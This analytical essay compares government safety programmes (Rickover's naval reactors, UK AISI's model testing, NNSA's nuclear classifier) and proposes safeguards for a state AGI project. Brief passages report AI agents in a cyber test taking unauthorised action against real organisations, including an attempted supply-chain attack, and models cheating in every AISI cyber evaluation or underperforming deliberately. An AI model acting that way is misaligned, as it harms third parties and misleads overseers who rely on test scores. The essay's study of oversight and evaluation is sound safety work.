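The US naval reactor programme is the best-known evidence that a government in a hurry can still put safety first. It began in the late 1940s, and its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955, at the height of the Cold War. In May 1979, two months after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, told Congress that the programme, then responsible for 153 reactors, had never had a reactor accident in 26 years of operation. Rickover was describing his own programme, but a serious reactor accident at sea or in a harbour would have been hard to hide.

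Rickover held a single post that gave him authority over both the Navy's and the AEC's parts of the programme, and he believed that when responsibility was shared, nobody was responsible. The programme had two dedicated laboratories and steady support from Congress, though not from the Navy or the Defense Department. By contrast, LOFT's managers reported to an official who had another project to finish, and they could lose money that Congress had approved.

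Rickover could also stop work, and several times ordered engineers to redesign or rebuild equipment despite the cost and delay. People often pressed him to make submarines smaller and lighter by using less radiation shielding. He refused, having calculated that removing 100 tons of shielding would make a typical submarine only 2 percent lighter but expose the crew to ten times as much radiation.

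Rickover was in charge of both building the programme's reactors and making them safe, the same combination of duties that caused trouble at the AEC. It probably worked better in the Navy for two reasons. The nuclear regulator and its advisory committee independently reviewed the safety of the ships' operation. Also, a submarine with an unreliable reactor was of little use to the Navy, so safety and performance mostly required the same engineering.

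That second condition may not hold for AI. A model that sometimes deceives its users can still write software and bring in contracts, so the person who has to deliver it has less reason to wait until the deception is fixed.

Shaw had learned from Rickover and used similar quality rules at LOFT, but they had the opposite effect on the safety margin. When Rickover stopped work on a reactor, he delayed the submarine it was meant for, whereas Shaw's stoppages at LOFT delayed only the experiment while power companies kept building reactors. A power to stop work therefore protects people only if it covers the dangerous system itself.

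After Rickover retired, the government kept his arrangement. A 1982 executive order, now part of federal law, makes the head of Naval Reactors responsible for every stage from research to disposal, including safety (Department of Energy, *Powering the Navy*). The statute also gives the head direct access to the energy secretary (OpenJurist, *50 USC 2406*). Because these powers are in law, a defense secretary who wanted submarines built faster could not remove them with a memorandum.

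Other agencies have found the arrangement hard to copy. Rickover told Congress about an admiral who asked for one of his procedures, hoping it would fix the engineering problems on the admiral's ships. It didn't, because the procedure depended on trained staff and the rest of the programme. NASA also studied the Navy's methods, and its *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) suggested giving independent technical and safety organisations a larger role in critical decisions. But a strong, independent safety office can also escape useful checks. GAO found that Naval Reactors had not obtained an independent estimate of the cost of a new building for spent fuel.

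### What to look for in a state AI project

The best evidence would be a record of every request for an exemption, with the date, the team that asked, the rule, and the decision. If a state project usually waived purchasing rules for training runs but not for evaluations, or answered capability teams in days and safety teams in months, it would be favouring capability work.

Equal approval rates could hide a large gap in exemptions. Suppose officials grant 80 percent of requests from both sides, but capability managers make 50 requests and safety researchers make five. The first group gets 40 exemptions and the second gets four. Safety researchers may ask less often because they need fewer exemptions, or because they have no senior official to ask for them. To find out which, an auditor would have to compare how long each team waited for staff, chips and access to models.

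An auditor could also check budget records to see whether safety teams spent the money Congress approved for them or whether managers moved it to a more urgent project, as Shaw did. Hiring records would show whether evaluators got the same special pay and fast clearances as engineers.

A late safety result would be the clearest test of whether the project put safety first. If officials went ahead with the next model and promised to finish the tests afterwards, they would be repeating what the AEC did with LOFT. If they delayed the training run until the testers had an answer, even with a rival close behind, that would be strong evidence that it did.

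## Government bodies that did safety work quickly

Britain's AI Security Institute was testing unreleased models within ten months of the government's first announcement. In April 2023 ministers promised £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI, and in June they put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, and took its current name in February 2025.

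UK AISI grew quickly at first. According to its progress reports, between October 2023 and early February 2024 it took on 23 researchers, recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and started testing models before their release. By May it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. For comparison, DARPA's AI Forge had not opened for applications eleven months after the White House promised it.

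### Pay, computing and access

AI companies pay far more than the civil service, so the government let the institute add a technical allowance to the usual salary. The institute has advertised jobs paying up to about £145,000. Companies still pay much more, but some of their staff joined anyway. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer in 2024, came from OpenAI.

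The government also gave the institute priority on its public research computers, which include Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 advanced chips. ABC News put the institute's annual budget at about eight times CAISSI's.

The institute got access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised early access in 2023, and the institute later signed a research agreement with DeepMind and began a partnership with Microsoft. Because access was voluntary, the institute could start testing without a new law, but companies can refuse further tests.

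### Results in days

In December 2025, UK AISI reported that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or more than one a month. It and the American centre jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. UK AISI also gave away Inspect, its software for running such tests, so other researchers could use it without a contract.

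The institute's latest results concern cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, so the institute needed a harder test. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took GPT-5.5's result as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

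AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The work took five months, according to Constantin (*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The private security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

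| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its public release, and published the results on 1 December, 18 days after testing ended. OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute said its results supported that rating.

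The test was easier than a real attack would be. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to go unsolved for much longer.

The institute measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and later models have exceeded even that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the 4.7-month rate, task length about doubles in the five months engineers need to build a test like Zero Energy. If a purchasing procedure added three months, task length would more than triple, and the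 test could be out of date before anyone used it.

Speed has also coincided with a serious accident. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later examined why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). On 1 October it described new security measures and the work still to do. A slower review of the test environment might have prevented the incident. That delay would have been part of the safety work, so a testing body should keep such checks when it reduces friction.

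### Sixteen months on nuclear risk

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic test whether a chatbot would reveal anything useful to a bomb builder. No private company could have supplied this help, because testers have to know which details are secret and why they matter. NNSA's experts already had that knowledge and the clearances to use it.

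The agency started testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, a month after its release, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment (Axios, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). After a year of tests, the agency and Anthropic began to build a defence. They announced it on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025), 16 months after testing began.

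The defence is a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the hardest part was that NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic generated artificial conversations to test the classifier, and NNSA checked the labels.

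The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful test prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of the 80.

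When Anthropic used the classifier on part of its real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These are good signs, but they don't measure how much the models could help a weapons programme, and Anthropic published no figure for that.

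Sixteen months is longer than UK AISI's cyber tests took, and Anthropic released several new models in that time. The delay did less harm than it might have because the warning signs describe conversations, so they apply to new models as well as old ones. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry group.

The partnership was easy to disrupt. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that after President Trump's February 2026 order against Anthropic, the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the company's technology. The order gave agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department's statement made no exception for nuclear testing. Anthropic also sued over the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label and lost in September, according to *Anthropic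 loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). The dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, but it endangered a safety project that both sides considered a success. Anthropic can keep running the classifier, but it would need NNSA's help to update the list of warning signs.

### Why testing is faster than alignment research

Both successes are mainly in evaluation, which needs fewer separate approvals than interpretability and is easier for officials to judge, because a testing team can list its tasks in advance and report a score. UK AISI has a shorter record on alignment and interpretability. In July 2025 it published an introduction to its work on "white box" control, which uses a model's internal activity to detect bad behaviour. In November it reported on tests for misalignment in three Claude models, including an unreleased version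 of Opus 4.5. Soon afterwards it tried ten methods of catching a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. Much of this research is still a kind of testing, since it checks whether a model is misaligned, or whether a detector works, before anyone knows how to correct the model. The institute has funded more basic research by outsiders through the Alignment Project.

Good evaluation also depends on the less mature work. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model cheats or hides what it can do, its score may mislead the officials who rely on it. Researchers can catch some of this with better scoring, but they may need to understand how the model works internally to catch the rest.

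A fast test also leaves most of the safety work undone. Zero Energy warned companies that some secure networks are no longer secure against AI, and the National Cyber Security Centre told them to reassess their defences, which each company still has to do. In the simple model of the safety margin, safety work ends when protection is in place, so a warning that arrives in 18 days helps only if people act on it.

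### Designing a state project that protects safety work

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could make a single AGI project safer if it ran one. The paper draws on interviews with specialists and takes no position on whether the government should run one. It recommends seven features: fast reporting of dangers, rules for pausing, a board with binding powers, internal audit and risk estimates, a division for foreign intelligence and crisis planning, a separate project on verifying international agreements, and a plan for using AI researchers.

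Several of these would speed up warnings or slow only capability work. One model for fast reporting is CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour, partly by sending each message to all recipients at once. In the earlier example, a tester's warning passed through four offices in turn, and the last, the White House, finished with it on day 30. If all four had received it on day 10, the White House would have dealt with it by day 15, two weeks before the model's release.

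Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately, though longer halts would need increasingly senior approval. Toyota's factory workers have a similar power to stop the production line. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power, and suggests a weaker alternative in which staff could only request an urgent pause. In either version, the delay falls on the dangerous system, as with Rickover's power to stop work on a reactor.

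The board is harder to assess. It would have to approve each large training run and each new use of a finished model inside the project, and the most consequential decisions would need more than a simple majority. Safety researchers also want to use the newest model, so a slow board could delay them too. Under the paper's proposal, the board could approve a model for some purposes and not others, so it could give safety researchers access first. These researchers would also have to help write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and this would take time from their research. Nobody has tried a board like this for AI. In the nuclear field, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has binding powers over power plants, while the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites can only make recommendations.

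The paper contains little about the ordinary friction of hiring, computing and grants. The table lists five ways to reduce this friction or limit its harm, with the closest thing to a trial of each.

| Design choice | Problem it addresses | Closest trial |
|---|---|---|
| Standing clearances | Each new tester waits for months | NNSA's experts, who were already cleared |
| Computing approved in advance | Each experiment needs its own request | UK AISI's priority on public computers |
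| Small grants with simple terms | Contracts take too long for small teams | UK AISI's grants of up to £200,000 |
| Protected publication | Officials can suppress a finding | Reports by government inspectors |
| Outside reviewers | Testers miss their own mistakes | The review of Zero Energy's design |

Standing clearances would do little for a researcher who has a new idea but no clearance, so it's better to keep that person's work outside the secret part of the project where possible. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes this for verification, which a national laboratory with lighter clearance rules could do because its staff would not need the project's models. Much theoretical alignment research could also be done outside the secret part, but interpretability research on the newest model could not.

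Getting computing approved in advance matters even when a test is cheap. A typical run on Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars, much less than the staff time officials would spend considering a request for it. UK AISI has also found that agents can do harder tasks when testers let them use more computing. If testers had to ask permission each time they raised the limit, they might stop too early and report that a dangerous model was safe. A yearly allotment controlled by the testers would avoid this, as long as managers could not take it back for a training run.

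Small grants haven't always been quick. UK AISI invited applications for its systemic safety grants, which fund research on how society can withstand AI's risks, on 15 October 2024 and announced 20 winners five and a half months later, on 3 April 2025. That was only a little faster than the Alignment Project's larger awards. Making a grant smaller doesn't shorten the wait much if applicants still go through competition and review. The institute has also offered bounties for new tests, which may suit short, well-defined jobs better.

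Hastings-Woodhouse points to a useful precedent for publishing AI test results. US law requires the Pentagon's inspector general to report to Congress twice a year, and the reports must become public within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security. A similar rule for AI tests would let officials remove dangerous details but not hold back every report indefinitely, as they have at CAISI. UK AISI publishes often, but it is part of a government department, so ministers could probably stop it from publishing.

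Outside review doesn't have to take long if the reviewers start early. The National Cyber Security Centre examined Zero Energy's design, and the institute still tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The reviewers missed the setup error that gave the models extra access, so the finished test may need to be checked as well as the design.

### Testers who do not build models

Neither UK AISI nor NNSA builds frontier models, which limits what we can infer from their speed about a state takeover. UK AISI had special pay and priority on public computers, and Britain had no frontier project of its own competing for the same engineers and chips. In a state AI project, capability teams would compete for them. The British case is good evidence that a government can exempt safety work from its usual rules, but weaker evidence that it would do so while racing to build the model.

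The history of these bodies also doesn't show how much friction the same government would impose on capability work, though it gives some idea of how little safety work can face. A British civil servant who waits two weeks for approval to buy software loses two weeks of safety work, but no British training run is subject to the same rule.

The most immediate problem for these bodies is that they depend on developers for access. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, but Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 two months earlier. The institute can test models with public weights without permission, and in July 2026 it assessed Kimi K3 with the American centre. But when UK AISI compared cyber skills that summer, the best models with public weights roughly matched closed models released four to seven months before them. Testers who lost access to closed models would therefore fall about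 four to seven months behind, however efficient their own offices were.

A state project could remove this dependence, since government testers would not have to ask a company for the model. But they would be testing their own employer's work. When UK AISI finds a dangerous ability in an OpenAI model, a private company has to answer for it. In a state project, the same finding could delay a programme that the testers' own minister, who would also control their budget, had promised to deliver.
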